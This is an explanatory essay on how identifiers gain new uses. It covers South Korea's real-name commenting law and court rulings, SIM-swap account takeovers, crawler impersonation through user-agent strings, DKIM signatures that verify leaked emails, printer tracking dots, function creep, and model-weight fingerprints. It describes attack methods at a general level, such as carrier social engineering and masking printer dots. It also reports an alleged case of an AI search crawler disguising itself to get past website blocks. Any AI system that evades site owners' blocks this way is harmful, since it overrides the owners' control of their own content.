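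### Whether abuse fell

Naver and Daum, the second-largest portal, began verifying commenters shortly before the deadline, and the early signs were poor. Within weeks, users were calling for the execution of 23 Koreans whom the Taliban had kidnapped in Afghanistan, according to *Malicious Internet Warriors Dodge Real-Name System* (Kim, 2007). But a few shocking posts can't show whether abuse had become more or less common.

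Cho and Kim made the most careful attempt to test whether traceability made people more polite. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words on two political forums, one where people wrote under nicknames and one, run by a newspaper, that had always displayed real names. They did this for the 60 days before and after the 2007 law, and did the same for 2006, when there was no such law. If traceability worked, swearing should have fallen on the nickname forum in 2007 and changed little elsewhere.

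| Share of posts with swear words | 60 days before | 60 days after |
|---|---|---|
| Nickname forum, 2007 | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| Nickname forum, 2006 | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| Real-name forum, 2007 | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| Real-name forum, 2006 | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the nickname forum, the share rose by 0.73 percentage points in 2006 and fell by 1.45 points in 2007. The difference between these changes suggests that the law reduced the share by about 2.2 points. But the same calculation gives an increase of about 1.8 points for the real-name forum, where the law should have made little difference. Ordinary year-to-year swings may therefore be nearly as large as the estimated effect.

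Over six months, the share of posts with swear words on the nickname forum fell further, from 5.58% to 3.26%. But the forum became much busier, so the average number of these posts rose from 1,025 to 1,351 a month. The fall in the share may also partly reflect a change in who was posting. Cho and Kim followed people who had sworn in the month before the law and found that those who posted once a month became less likely to swear again, while the heaviest posters became more likely to. Most large sites had been verifying members for years, so any improvement may have come more from publicity about the law than from the checks themselves.

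A later study found more abuse on sites that verified their users. *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming* (Cho and Kwon, 2015) examined 13,219 political comments on 26 news sites during the two weeks before the April 2012 election. The law was being phased out, and only five of the sites still followed it. On those five, 18.1% of comments contained swearing or name-calling, compared with 11.5% on the others.

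Verification probably didn't make people ruder. The sites chose whether to keep verifying, and they attracted different commenters. People who wrote ten or more comments produced 48% of the comments on the verifying sites and 21% on the rest. Cho and Kwon adjusted for how much each person wrote, and the gap in rudeness remained, but they couldn't adjust for differences between the newspapers' readers. Comments from people who logged in with a social network account, which usually displayed their profile, were less often abusive (10.7% against 17.0%). These people had chosen to be visible, so this comparison also can't separate the effect of visibility from differences between the commenters.

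An often-cited study by the regulator, the Korea Communications Commission, found that the law had reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, according to Poynter (2012). Overall, the law may have modestly reduced swearing on some forums, but the evidence doesn't establish that it did. Neither of the two academic studies examined the law's other purpose, which was to help victims find out whom to sue.

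### The Constitutional Court's decisions

The regulator argued that the law was milder than its critics claimed. Websites didn't have to show anyone's real name, and people who only read comments didn't have to identify themselves. The regulator also argued that commenters would be more careful if they knew a victim could trace them, and that if they weren't, the victim would have a starting point for finding them. The policy had public support. Choi, Choi and Lee surveyed opinion about it in *Freedom of expression and the verification of identity policy in Korea* and judged it a partial success.

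In August 2012 all eight Constitutional Court judges who heard the case found the law unconstitutional. The court accepted that the aim was legitimate and that verification could serve it, but held that the state could achieve it by less intrusive means. Investigators could often trace an abuser through an internet address, and victims could have posts taken down and seek damages. The court conceded that tracing might fail if the abuser had used someone else's computer or user ID, but pointed out that verification would also fail if the abuser used someone else's name and resident number.

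The judges then weighed the law's benefits against its costs. Research submitted by the regulator itself showed no significant fall in defamatory posts, and users could move to foreign sites. Among the costs, people unsure of what the law prohibited might stay silent, and stored identities could leak or be used for other purposes. Because an identifier meant for tracing speakers had become a requirement for posting, foreigners and overseas Koreans without a resident number often couldn't comment at all.

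A separate ban on websites collecting resident numbers had taken effect five days before the ruling, according to The Next Web's *All change in Korea where websites will stop collecting visitor ID numbers* (2012). The election rule lasted until January 2021, when the court struck it down as well. Three dissenting justices argued that during a campaign, false claims on a well-known news site could spread too fast for debate to correct them.

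Neither the ban nor the 2012 ruling helped people whose numbers had already leaked. Five victims of the Nate breach asked their district offices for new numbers, but the offices refused because the rules allowed changes only in limited cases. The interior ministry told the court that letting people change their numbers would disrupt administration, and estimated that reform could cost up to 670 billion won ($571 million). The court ruled for the victims in December 2015. *Resident registration number change should be allowed* (Lee, 2015) reported that the court accepted the purpose of the number system, but held that banning changes without considering the harm from leaks was excessive. Critics feared that criminals would use new numbers to escape their pasts, and the court answered that a fair body could review each application. It left the old law in force until the end of 2017 to give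 legislators time, and in May 2016 they created a commission to decide on number changes.

One surviving part of the 2007 law required government agencies and public companies to verify people who posted on their message boards. In June 2019 a man tried to comment on several such boards, including one run by the National Human Rights Commission, and found that he had to identify himself first. The Constitutional Court of Korea's *Case on Identity Verification System on Message Boards of Public Institutions* (2022) upheld the requirement. The majority reasoned that these boards mostly host discussion of public matters and that abuse could damage their credibility and disrupt the institutions' work. It added that critics could still write anonymously elsewhere and that institutions had no general duty to run a board. It also thought that removing a post or punishing its author later would work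 less well than checking identity beforehand.

The court upheld the requirement by five votes to four, according to Choi in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System on Public Institution*. The court needs six votes to strike down a law, so the requirement would have survived even if one justice in the majority had changed sides. The dissenting justices argued that anonymity matters most when people criticise the state, and that the requirement would lead people to censor themselves on the state's own boards. They said a narrower law could require identification where an institution needed to know who was writing, as with petitions.

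## Phone numbers, browser names, email signatures and printer dots

People have also found new uses for identifiers designed by engineers, without any law like South Korea's. A phone number identifies the line the network should ring, and a browser's name identifies the software requesting a web page. An email signature helps the receiving server catch forged mail, and the tiny yellow dots that many colour laser printers add to a page help police trace forged banknotes. People later used all four to decide who someone was, what to let them do, or where a document came from.

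### Phone numbers as keys to accounts

A mobile carrier keeps a record linking each phone number to a SIM card, and sends calls and texts to whichever phone holds that card. People keep their numbers for years, and Americans can take theirs to a new carrier, so websites began using the number to let customers reset forgotten passwords. The site texts a short code to the number, and whoever enters the code can set a new password. Many sites also text a code at login, as a second check after the password.

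Sending a code to a phone number tests whether someone controls the line, which reciting the number does not, but the carrier decides who has that control. In a SIM swap, an attacker calls the carrier, pretends to be the customer and asks to move the number to a new SIM card. If the carrier agrees, the codes go to the attacker.

*An Empirical Study of Wireless Carrier Authentication for SIM Swaps* (Lee, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020) examines how easily American carriers would move a customer's phone number to a new SIM card. The Princeton University researchers opened prepaid accounts for ten invented customers at each of five carriers and used every account for at least a week. In mid-2019, research assistants called customer service, said the SIM card seemed faulty and asked to switch to a new one. To imitate an attacker who knew only the customer's name and phone number, they answered any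 other security question wrongly or said they had forgotten the answer. The carriers moved the number in 39 of the 50 calls.

| Carrier | Successful swaps out of 10 | What the carrier accepted as proof |
|---|---|---|
| AT&T | 10 | Last payment (8), recent calls (2) |
| T-Mobile | 10 | Recent calls (10) |
| Verizon | 10 | Recent calls (9), last payment (1) |
| Tracfone | 6 | Nothing (6) |
| US Mobile | 3 | Nothing (3) |

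Questions about recent calls and payments are a weak identity check because an attacker can create both. Anyone could buy a refill card in a shop, add the credit to the victim's account and quote that payment to the clerk. An attacker who needed a recently dialled number could trick the victim into ringing one. In four calls the clerk accepted details of incoming calls, which an attacker can produce by phoning the victim. One right answer was enough, even after wrong answers to earlier questions. Tracfone and US Mobile asked questions that the simulated attacker couldn't answer, but their staff sometimes moved the number anyway.

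Four of the five carriers accepted account or biographical details as proof of identity from callers who wanted to take over a phone line. The FCC's 2007 rule didn't allow carriers to accept such details even from callers who wanted only a list of calls. An attacker who had taken over the line could then also pass the rule's call-back check.

The test covered only prepaid accounts, which made up about a fifth of American mobile connections. The researchers also tried one contract account at each of three carriers and suggested, very tentatively, that the checks there might be stronger. The FCC's acting chair, Jessica Rosenworcel, said the study had found that four out of five SIM-swap attempts in the United States succeed. Her remark, which Lee and colleagues quote on the study's website, goes well beyond this evidence.

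The researchers also examined 145 websites that sent codes by phone, to see what an attacker could do with a stolen number. At 83 of them, the recommended or compulsory settings would let in an attacker who had both the number and the user's password. At 17, a user could end up with settings that let an attacker in with the number alone, because the site would reset the password by text and then send the login code to the same number.

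Two months after Lee, Kaiser and colleagues warned the 17 companies, nine of the sites, including PayPal and Venmo, were still open to this attack by default (*Vulnerability reporting is dysfunctional*). PayPal had replied that the carriers needed to fix the problem. The carriers were careless with numbers, but PayPal had chosen to rely on them. The carriers had set up their checks for a phone service, and the study suggests that they hadn't adjusted to numbers also being used to protect money.

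An attacker may be able to take over an account without deceiving a carrier, by signing up for a phone number the account's owner has given up. Americans give up 35 million phone numbers a year, according to *Security policy audits* (2022), and carriers reissue many of them. In 2021 Lee and Narayanan sampled 259 numbers available to new customers at two large carriers and found that 171 were still linked to somebody's account on a popular website.

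Reported losses from SIM swaps fell from $48.8 million in 2023 to $26.0 million in 2024 and $17.4 million in 2025, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which counts complaints to the bureau's internet crime centre. Complaints hardly changed, going from 1,075 to 971, so the average loss fell from about $45,000 to $18,000. A few very large thefts could account for much of that fall. A single SIM swap cost one T-Mobile customer $38 million in cryptocurrency, more than twice the FBI's total for 2025, and T-Mobile paid $33 million over it. The totals also leave out victims who never complained to the FBI.

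T-Mobile says successful SIM swaps against its customers have fallen by more than 99% since 2022 (Keverenge, 2026, *T-Mobile says it's winning the fight against SIM swap attacks*). It credits stricter identity checks and a setting that lets customers block changes to their SIM. This is a much steeper fall than in complaints to the FBI. Both figures could be right if most of T-Mobile's improvement came before 2023, or if most recent victims used other carriers.

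New federal rules may not explain much of the improvement, because they were delayed. In late 2023 the FCC (2023) told carriers to authenticate customers securely before moving a number and to notify them immediately of any request, but it delayed key provisions indefinitely. In 2024 it decided that carriers need not comply with any of the rules until the White House budget office had approved them, according to tlp.law's *FCC Amends SIM Swapping/Port-Out Fraud Compliance Date* (2024). The budget office approved them in January 2025, but the law firm Nelson Mullins advised that the revised rules would take effect only after the FCC published a further notice.

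### Browser names as a condition of access

Whenever a browser requests a web page, it sends a line of text called the user-agent string, which names the software. Tim Berners-Lee's 1992 description of the web's protocol included this line for gathering statistics and tracing software that broke the protocol's rules. By 1996 the published standard had added another purpose, letting websites adapt pages to the limitations of particular browsers.

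Web designers were already doing this. Netscape's browser, which called itself "Mozilla", could divide a page into frames when many others couldn't, so some sites sent pages with frames only to software that gave that name. Microsoft's Internet Explorer soon handled frames too but didn't receive them. Microsoft solved this by having its browser call itself "Mozilla" and putting its real name in brackets. Later browsers did much the same, and Chrome on a Windows computer now sends something like this:

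`Mozilla/5.0 (Windows NT 10.0; Win64; x64) AppleWebKit/537.36 (KHTML, like Gecko) Chrome/140.0.0.0 Safari/537.36`

Most of these names belong to other browsers, or to the page-drawing software inside them. Each is there because some websites once gave better pages to browsers that sent that name. In 2019 Vivaldi, a small browser built on the same code as Chrome, stopped sending its own name to most sites because some had been turning its users away, even though their pages worked in Vivaldi.

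The browser makers' false claims did little harm, and their users mostly benefited. Website owners had more trouble with bots, programs that fetch pages automatically. Many sites block unknown bots but allow Google's crawler because they want to appear in its search results. Some also let it read articles that human visitors must pay for. A scraper can try to get the same access by calling itself "Googlebot".

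In 2014 the security company Incapsula reported that about one in 24 visits to its customers' sites under Googlebot's name came from an impostor. Impostors have since commonly used the names of AI companies' crawlers too. In 2025 the security company HUMAN studied traffic under the names of 16 well-known AI crawlers and scrapers, and judged 5.7% of it fake. The two figures cover different bots and different customers, so they don't show a trend, and both come from companies that sell protection against bots. Impersonating a crawler takes no skill, because changing the name takes one line of code.

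Bots also pretend to be ordinary browsers. For *Good Bot, Bad Bot* (2021), Li, Azad and colleagues set up 100 websites that no person had any reason to visit and recorded 26.4 million requests over seven months. They compared the name each bot gave with the way it opened an encrypted connection, which differs from one piece of software to another. At least 86.2% of the bots claimed to be Firefox or Chrome but were simple download tools.

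The internet company Cloudflare made a similar accusation against the AI search company Perplexity in August 2025. It said that when websites blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers, Perplexity fetched their pages with software that identified itself as Chrome on a Mac. Perplexity denied this and said the traffic Cloudflare had attributed to it came from another firm.

A website can check whether a visitor that claims to be Googlebot is genuine. The site looks up the domain name registered for the visitor's internet address, checks that the name belongs to Google, and then looks up the name to confirm that it leads back to the same address. An impostor can copy Googlebot's name but would find it much harder to send requests from Google's addresses. The method works only for bots whose operators keep such records or publish their addresses, which is one reason engineers are developing signed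 requests for bots.

### Email signatures as lasting evidence

Email was designed without any check on the sender's address, so anyone could put a bank's address in the "From" line. DomainKeys Identified Mail, or DKIM, lets the receiving server check whether a message passed through the domain that claims to have handled it. The sending server computes a short digest of the text and the main headers, signs it with the domain's private key, and attaches the signature to the message along with a label for the key, called a selector. The receiving server uses the selector to find the matching public key in the domain name system. For Gmail, the key might be at 20230601._domainkey.gmail.com. If the signature doesn't match, the server has a reason to suspect the message.

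This takes a moment, and the recipient rarely needs the signature after the message arrives. The 2007 DKIM standard said that message archiving was "not a design goal". But mail servers usually leave the signature in the message, and anyone who has the public key can still check it years later. A sender can include an expiry date, but someone checking a stolen email can ignore the date.

In 2016 WikiLeaks published thousands of emails that hackers had stolen from John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign. When some Democrats suggested that the emails might have been altered, outsiders checked the DKIM signatures and showed that disputed messages were genuine. *Ok Google* gives the leak as an example of DKIM's unintended side effect. In 2022 The Washington Post asked two security experts to examine a copy of the hard drive from a laptop said to have belonged to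 Hunter Biden. They confirmed nearly 22,000 of its roughly 129,000 emails, mainly by checking signatures. They couldn't confirm the rest, which may still be genuine.

The signatures in these cases worked correctly. They showed that the words were unchanged since the domain's server signed them, but not who had typed them or whether the thief had left out other messages that would make the published ones look better.

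Even so, the signature proves more than most senders would choose to prove. The writer's email provider signs ordinary messages automatically, for the benefit of the recipient's server. If a thief publishes a stolen message, the signature lets the public believe it is real without trusting the thief, which makes it harder for the writer to deny. In *KeyForge*, Specter, Park and Green argue that this helps criminals sell stolen mail or blackmail its owners.

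In 2020, Matthew Green, who co-wrote KeyForge, proposed to Google that mail providers change their DKIM keys often, wait until all the mail signed with an old key has arrived, and then publish the old private key. Anyone could then forge a message with a valid signature from the old period, so a signature on a stolen email from that time would prove very little. New mail would remain protected because its key would still be secret.

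Deleting the old public key from the domain name system wouldn't have the same effect as publishing the private key, because other people may have kept a copy. *The DKIM Public Key Archive* has collected about a million old keys and used them to verify old leaks. A copied public key is not much use for verifying leaks once everyone has the matching private key.

How well the proposal works depends on how often the provider changes its keys. Gmail used one key, with a selector dated October 2016, for more than four years. If Google had published the private key at the end of that period, thieves would have had years to show stolen messages to others first. A thief can also preserve the evidence by getting an independent timestamp on a message before the private key is published, because nobody outside the provider could have forged the signature then.

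Publishing keys would also make leaks harder to verify. A reporter who receives old emails from a whistleblower would lose an easy way to tell whether they were real, and a powerful person could more easily deny having written them. Courts would lose less, since they can call witnesses and order providers to hand over records. So the proposal mostly trades the public's ability to verify leaks for the privacy of everyone who uses email.

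Some people who run their own mail servers have adopted the idea. In *DKIM*, diziet (2023) announced a free tool that changes a server's keys and publishes the old ones automatically. KeyForge goes further by replacing ordinary DKIM signatures with ones that become forgeable after a set delay.

### Printer dots

Many colour laser printers cover each page with a pattern of yellow dots too small and pale to notice. In 2004 a Xerox researcher, Peter Crean, told PC World that his company had developed the technology about 20 years earlier, amid fears that people would forge banknotes on colour copiers. With a suspicious note and the manufacturer's sales records, the police could trace the machine to its buyer. The US Secret Service, which investigates counterfeiting, had an arrangement with several printer makers.

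In 2005, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, worked out how to read the dots printed by one series of Xerox machines. The dots form a grid of 15 columns and 8 rows, repeated all over the page. They can be seen with a magnifying glass under blue light, and they encode the printer's serial number and the date and time of printing. The printer adds the grid to letters and leaflets as well as forged banknotes, so the dots can help trace any page it prints.

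The best-known leak case is that of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency. In June 2017 The Intercept published a scan of a secret agency report about Russian interference in the 2016 election. The security researcher Robert Graham found the yellow dots in the scan and decoded them within hours. The dots encoded a printer's serial number and a printing date of 9 May 2017. By then the FBI had arrested Winner, who later pleaded guilty and was sentenced to more than five years in prison.

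The public record doesn't show that the dots gave Winner away, though many people concluded that they had. According to the FBI's affidavit, the agency noticed that the pages looked folded or creased, which suggested that someone had printed them and carried them out by hand. Its records showed that six people had printed the report, and Winner's work computer showed that she had been in email contact with the news organisation. The affidavit doesn't mention the dots, and although investigators may have read them, they wouldn't have needed to.

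Graham's reading still shows that once a page becomes public, anyone can use the dots to learn when it was printed and on which machine. The agency could also have compared the serial number and date with its printing records.

### False claims and true marks

Websites ran into trouble with phone numbers and browser names because they accepted false claims, treating a SIM swapper as their customer and a scraper as Google's crawler. Better authentication helps. For instance, a website can ask for a physical security key at login and check a bot's IP address as well as its name.

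The email signatures and printer dots were accurate, and they caused trouble for people who hadn't expected anyone to use them that way. Better authentication would make this worse. A stronger DKIM signature would have made Podesta's emails at least as easy to verify, and a more reliable dot pattern would make a leaker easier to trace. People who want to limit these uses have to reduce how much the marks prove, or how long they prove it.

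The two problems also differ in who gains. Hardly anyone but the thief benefits when a carrier hands over a stranger's phone number, but many people may benefit from a true mark. Voters learned from genuine signatures that published emails were real, and printer dots help the police catch forgers. Arguments about true marks are therefore partly about who should be able to use them, and better technology can't settle that question.

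A mark that is reliable today may not stay reliable. In 2018 researchers at the Technical University of Dresden released free software that reads printer dots and masks them by adding more. It can also add dots that the user chooses, so an investigator who relies on the dots alone could accuse the owner of a printer that never produced the page.

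## Why identifiers gain new uses, and when they do not

Critics often call new uses like those of the Social Security number and the Korean resident number "function creep". According to the Dutch legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops, hundreds of publications a year used the term before anyone analysed it. In *The concept of function creep* (2021), he defined the term as an "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable change" in what a data-processing system properly does.

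### What the definition requires

"Transformative" means that the system starts doing a different kind of thing. The Social Security number gained a new function when bank clerks began to accept it as evidence of who was calling, but not when the Social Security Board numbered another million workers, because the larger system still kept wage records. Some cases are harder to classify, such as state unemployment agencies' adoption of the number in 1937, which could count as a new use or as the old use in another office.

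Function creep can happen "imperceptibly" even when the change is public. Koops writes that creep causes concern partly because people have "insufficiently acknowledged" the change as transformative. *Function creep, altered affordances, and safeguard rollbacks* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), by the legal scholar Markus Naarttijärvi, describes a Swedish example. In the 1970s Sweden allowed preventive phone tapping of suspected members of terrorist organisations whom it wanted to deport but couldn't. This affected at most about three people a year, and legislators admitted it was a serious departure from normal safeguards. Official committees in 1988 and 1989 refused to extend it to other people. But in 2007 the government gave the security service much wider powers to monitor people, and cited the old law to argue that this was nothing new. These laws were public, but each looked like a small step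 from the last.

"Contestable" means that people could reasonably object to the change, so it calls for a debate, though it may still turn out to be a good idea. Koops distinguishes creep from innovation by its lack of acknowledgement, so a change that people recognised, debated and accepted would presumably not count as creep, even if it did harm.

This makes the definition narrower than common usage. *Function creep and privacy*, from the Dutch justice ministry's research centre, counts any process that adds functions to a system built for other purposes, or links it to a system with another function. Eurodac, the European Union's fingerprint database for asylum seekers, fits this broader definition. According to EDRi's *Eurodac database repurposed to surveil migrants*, a revision begun in 2016 added names, travel documents and new groups of migrants, and made the database a multi-purpose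 tool of migration policy. It's doubtful that Eurodac meets Koops's test, because legislators made these changes openly. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) reads Koops even more strictly, as describing expansion without an explicit decision, which would exclude the Korean real-name law. But the National Assembly's vote for that law didn't help the people whose resident numbers leaked, so "reuse" is a more useful word for all these cases.

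### Kornweitz's objection

Kornweitz argues in *Change as a trace of dominant norms* that creep is how algorithmic systems normally work. Developers build systems such as face recognition so that people can repurpose them. Calling a new use "creep" treats it as an exception, which suggests that somebody otherwise has the system under control. It also assumes that the system has a proper purpose, which Kornweitz thinks powerful people usually decide.

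Kornweitz adds that people can suffer even if a new use never happens. Local workers help the World Food Programme enter aid recipients' biometric data in a database. When the programme announced a partnership with the American data company Palantir, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared that the Assad government would suspect them of supplying data to American agencies and retaliate. The programme said that Palantir had no access to personal data, but the workers still had reason to be afraid.

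Kornweitz is a little unfair to Koops when he gives Koops's definition as an example of blaming creep on a system's technical properties, because the definition doesn't mention causes. Koops also treats "function creep" as a term of disapproval that people use to start an argument about what a system should do, which is close to Kornweitz's view. They disagree more clearly about remedies. Koops recommends regular reviews in which the people running a system justify its new uses or make them more acceptable. Kornweitz thinks the belief that designers can control a system's use is what allows creep.

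Kornweitz's argument is strong for identifiers, because people can use a number as a password without redesigning it, and the issuer often can't stop them. But the claim that every system gains new uses all the time can't explain why thieves want Social Security numbers and ignore the serial numbers of washing machines.

New uses also take work, and sometimes the work fails. *Reassembling surveillance creep* (Bøge and Lauritsen, 2017) examines the Danish police's DNA database, which opened in 2000 for serious crimes such as homicide, sexual assault and arson. The police couldn't register people charged with burglary, but they were allowed to store unidentified DNA from any crime scene. A new technique could extract a profile from the saliva on a cigarette butt, and police on the island of Bornholm began collecting the butts and drink bottles that burglars left behind. When they charged someone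 with burglary, they compared that person's DNA with the stored traces without adding it to the database. One early suspect matched four traces and eventually faced 44 counts of burglary and theft.

Other districts copied the method. By 2004, unidentified profiles from burglaries outnumbered all other profiles in the database combined, and in 2005 parliament agreed to let the police register burglars too. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) warns that powers to trace AI agents could spread from serious crime to minor infractions in much the same way.

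A plan to connect Europe's DNA databases went less smoothly. Seven countries signed a treaty in 2005, and the network was due to cover the whole European Union by August 2011. Some countries had no database, and others used incompatible software. Profiles from different countries had only some markers in common, which created a risk of false matches until geneticists agreed on additional shared markers. When Bøge and Lauritsen wrote, Denmark still wasn't fully connected. The governments wanted this new use and had a legal mandate for it, but practical obstacles delayed it for years.

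### What makes an identifier worth reusing

Organisations reuse an identifier that others created when it is more convenient than the alternatives. Wide coverage matters because a bank can't organise its files by a number that half its customers lack. Stability matters too, because if the number changed every year, old records would be hard to match to new ones. Both were among the qualities that the 1973 committee wanted in a universal identifier.

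Numbers are also easy to check. A clerk can compare the nine digits of a Social Security number in a few seconds without special equipment. *Risks of Identity Theft* (2007), an article in the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City's economic review, observes that friends recognise each other by face and voice, while businesses rely on details that work at a distance, such as addresses and Social Security numbers.

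Organisations also build new identifiers on old ones, as *Formalising Surveillance and Identity* (2014) explains. An online shop may open an account for anyone with an address and a card number, and the card number depends on the bank's records. The shop doesn't have to find out who the customer is, but it inherits any mistake the bank made.

The value of joining records grows quickly with the number of databases. If ten databases use the same number, there are 45 pairs that someone could match, and an eleventh database adds ten more. *The irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (Carrigan, 2015) quotes the media scholar Mark Andrejevic, who thought repurposing was "all but irresistible" because the methods that companies use to assess credit risk can also serve the hunt for terrorists. An organisation that controls an identity system can link databases itself. Pakistan's national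 identity system, for example, gained links to criminal databases to help investigators, according to *Digital identity architectures* (2023).

A law can spread a new use much faster than habit can. Once a law lists a number as acceptable proof, a clerk has little reason to ask whether it is good proof. India's Aadhaar Act of 2016 allowed organisations to accept an Aadhaar number, the country's 12-digit identity number, as proof of identity "for any purpose", subject to authentication. *Is India's Unique Identification Number a legally valid identification?* (2018) objects that people widely regarded the number as proof of identity, residence and address, which goes further than the Act's wording.

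People's objections may also weaken once a system is in place. Bøge and Lauritsen cite Dahl and Sætnan's argument that creep happens partly because installing a surveillance technology changes people's moral views about it.

### A simple model of who pays

According to Moore and Anderson (2011), information systems tend to fail when the person responsible for protecting them isn't the one who suffers from the failure. This is a general reason why an organisation would keep using a weak check after fraud became common.

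Suppose a firm can check its customers by asking for a number it already has, or it can pay $2 more per account for a better check. With the cheaper check, fraud occurs on 0.1% of accounts, and the better check would prevent all of it. Each fraud costs the firm $500 and other people $3,000. These figures are illustrative.

| Per account | Firm | Other people | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saving from reusing the number | $2.00 | $0.00 | $2.00 |
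| Expected loss from fraud | $0.50 | $3.00 | $3.50 |
| Net result | $1.50 gain | $3.00 loss | $1.50 loss |

The firm expects to lose $0.50 (0.001 × $500), less than the $2 it saves, so it reuses the number. Reuse stays profitable for the firm until the fraud rate passes 0.4% ($2 ÷ $500). Counting everyone's losses, reuse stops being worthwhile at about 0.057% ($2 ÷ $3,500). Between those two rates, reuse benefits the firm but leaves people as a whole worse off.

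A law that made the firm pay half of other people's losses would raise its cost per fraud to $2,000. Its expected loss would then be $2.00 per account, exactly cancelling the saving. Any further liability would make the better check cheaper.

The result depends heavily on how much fraud the better check stops. If it stopped only half, it would prevent $1.75 of losses for $2, and reusing the number would be the right choice for everyone. The model also assumes a fixed fraud rate, although each firm that stores the number raises the rate for the others.

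Some evidence suggests that lenders behave like the firm in the model. The legal scholar Chris Hoofnagle studied cases of identity theft, including one in which a thief got credit from the department store Kohl's in a law professor's name. According to TeachPrivacy's *Identity Theft*, he concluded that identity theft happens largely because companies make an economic decision to let it happen. Schneier's *Externalities and Identity Theft* discusses the same study and mentions an application with an incorrect Social Security number. It argues that lenders grant credit even in doubtful cases because they make more money that way and victims bear most of the cost.

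American credit card companies are liable for all but the first $50 of a fraud. Schneier points out in *Mitigating Identity Theft* that they developed systems to spot suspicious transactions and put little effort into authenticating the cardholder. But they also pushed most of the costs of fraud onto merchants. Liability gives a company a reason both to reduce fraud and to make someone else pay for it.

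### Aircraft, cars and websites

Some widely used identifiers have helped to hold people accountable without causing as much fraud as the Social Security number has. Aircraft display registration marks, often called tail numbers, and many countries keep public registers of them. After a crash, investigators can use the tail number to find the aircraft's owner and maintenance history. In the mid-2000s, journalists put hobbyists' records of tail numbers to a new use by tracing planes that the CIA had used to carry terrorism suspects to secret prisons.

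A tail number is a poor target for fraud because nobody will hand over a plane or money to someone who merely recites it. Someone could paint a false number on a plane, but it would also have to match the flight plan, the radio transponder and the aircraft's papers. The weak point is usually the link between the number and a person. The registered owner may be a trust or a shell company, so tracing the number can lead only to a lawyer's office.

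Tail numbers also expose people who would rather not be followed. In 2022 Twitter suspended an account where Jack Sweeney, a student, had been posting the movements of Elon Musk's jet. Musk called the posts a threat to his safety. American owners can now ask the aviation regulator to hide their names and addresses from the public register, which protects their privacy but makes it harder for outsiders to do what the journalists did.

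Car number plates work in a similar way. *Formalising Surveillance and Identity* gives the example of a badly driven car, whose plate can be used to send its keeper a letter. The plate doesn't identify the driver, who may be someone else. British law therefore requires the keeper, as the person most likely to know, to tell the police who was driving, and penalises keepers who don't. Criminals get around this by copying the plate of a similar car, whose innocent keeper then receives the fines.

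A plate can do much more harm when anyone can use it to find the owner's address. In 1989 an obsessed fan murdered the actress Rebecca Schaeffer at her home after a private investigator got her address from California's motor vehicle records. In 1994 Congress restricted the release of such records, with many exceptions. Plates have hardly changed since then, but cameras that read them automatically have made it cheap to record where millions of cars go, which once required police officers with notebooks.

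Website certificates have the strongest technical protection. A certificate ties a public key to a particular domain, and a copy is useless to anyone without the matching private key. Certificates also expire, which limits how long a mistake can last.

The main danger is an issuer vouching for the wrong party. In 2011 a hacker broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created false certificates for Google and other sites, which someone used to spy on internet users in Iran. Browser makers stopped trusting DigiNotar, and it was bankrupt within weeks, whereas the firm in the cost model could leave most of the loss to others. Browsers later began to require public logs of new certificates, which let domain owners spot any they never requested.

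Many people still took the padlock in the browser's address bar as a sign that a business was honest, when it only meant that the connection was encrypted and the certificate matched the domain. Fraudsters could get a genuine certificate for a misleading domain they controlled. Google removed the padlock from Chrome's address bar in 2023, partly because so many people misunderstood it.

All three identifiers gained new uses, which supports the idea that people will reuse a widely available identifier. The history gives less support to the idea that reuse usually leads to mass fraud. Mass fraud seems to depend mostly on whether someone can get something valuable just by knowing the identifier.

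### Choosing cases because they failed

Social Security numbers and Korean resident numbers are famous because they caused trouble. Someone who studies only such cases will find that reuse always ends badly, because identifiers reused without trouble are left out.

This also makes it hard to identify causes. In an invented example, 80 of 100 identifiers have wide coverage. Ten of the 100 cause serious harm, and eight of those ten have wide coverage. So do 72 of the other 90, which is also 80%, so coverage makes no difference to harm. A researcher who looked only at the harmful ten might still blame wide coverage, because most of them have it.

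The term "function creep" adds to the problem because it expresses disapproval, so writers mostly apply it to changes they dislike. The book trade introduced standard book numbers in the 1960s to handle orders by computer, and readers now use them to find books in libraries and online shops. Hardly anyone calls this function creep, so a search for the term won't find it. Harmful uses can be undercounted too, because some, such as the secret matching of records, may never come to light.

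Including tail numbers, number plates and certificates doesn't solve this, because they were chosen for having worked fairly well. A fair test would choose identifiers without regard to how they turned out. For instance, researchers could list every identifier that governments issued to at least a million people or things between 1950 and 2000, then record the new uses and harms of each. Without a sample like this, nobody can say what share of identifiers go wrong.

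Some conclusions don't depend on that share. Reciting a number that thousands of clerks know is weak evidence of identity, no matter how many other identifiers have caused no trouble. The famous cases help explain how such a mistake happens and whom it harms, but they are poor evidence of how likely it is to happen with the next identifier.

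## Model fingerprints and watermarks as evidence

A model fingerprint can connect an AI model to others with the same origins. A watermark can connect a text to the software that generated it, and a signed record can connect a photograph to a camera. Each can be strong evidence of a narrow fact. Problems usually arise when someone uses it to support a broader claim, such as that a company stole a model or that a student cheated.

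### Fingerprints in a model's weights

A language model's weights begin as random numbers, which training then adjusts, so two models that begin from different numbers end up with different weights even if they learn from the same text. When a developer takes someone else's finished model and trains it further, the weights keep much of their original structure. A natural fingerprint is a measurable feature of that structure. According to *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026), detecting these fingerprints usually requires access to the weights, and they are weak when a developer has merged several models or trained a new one to imitate another's output.

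*Ghost in the Transformer* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compares models by their weight matrices' singular values, which measure how strongly each matrix stretches its input in different directions. It uses the large singular values because further training mostly changes the small ones. Someone hiding a copy could reorder or rescale the weights without changing what the model does, so the method first multiplies certain pairs of matrices together, which cancels such changes.

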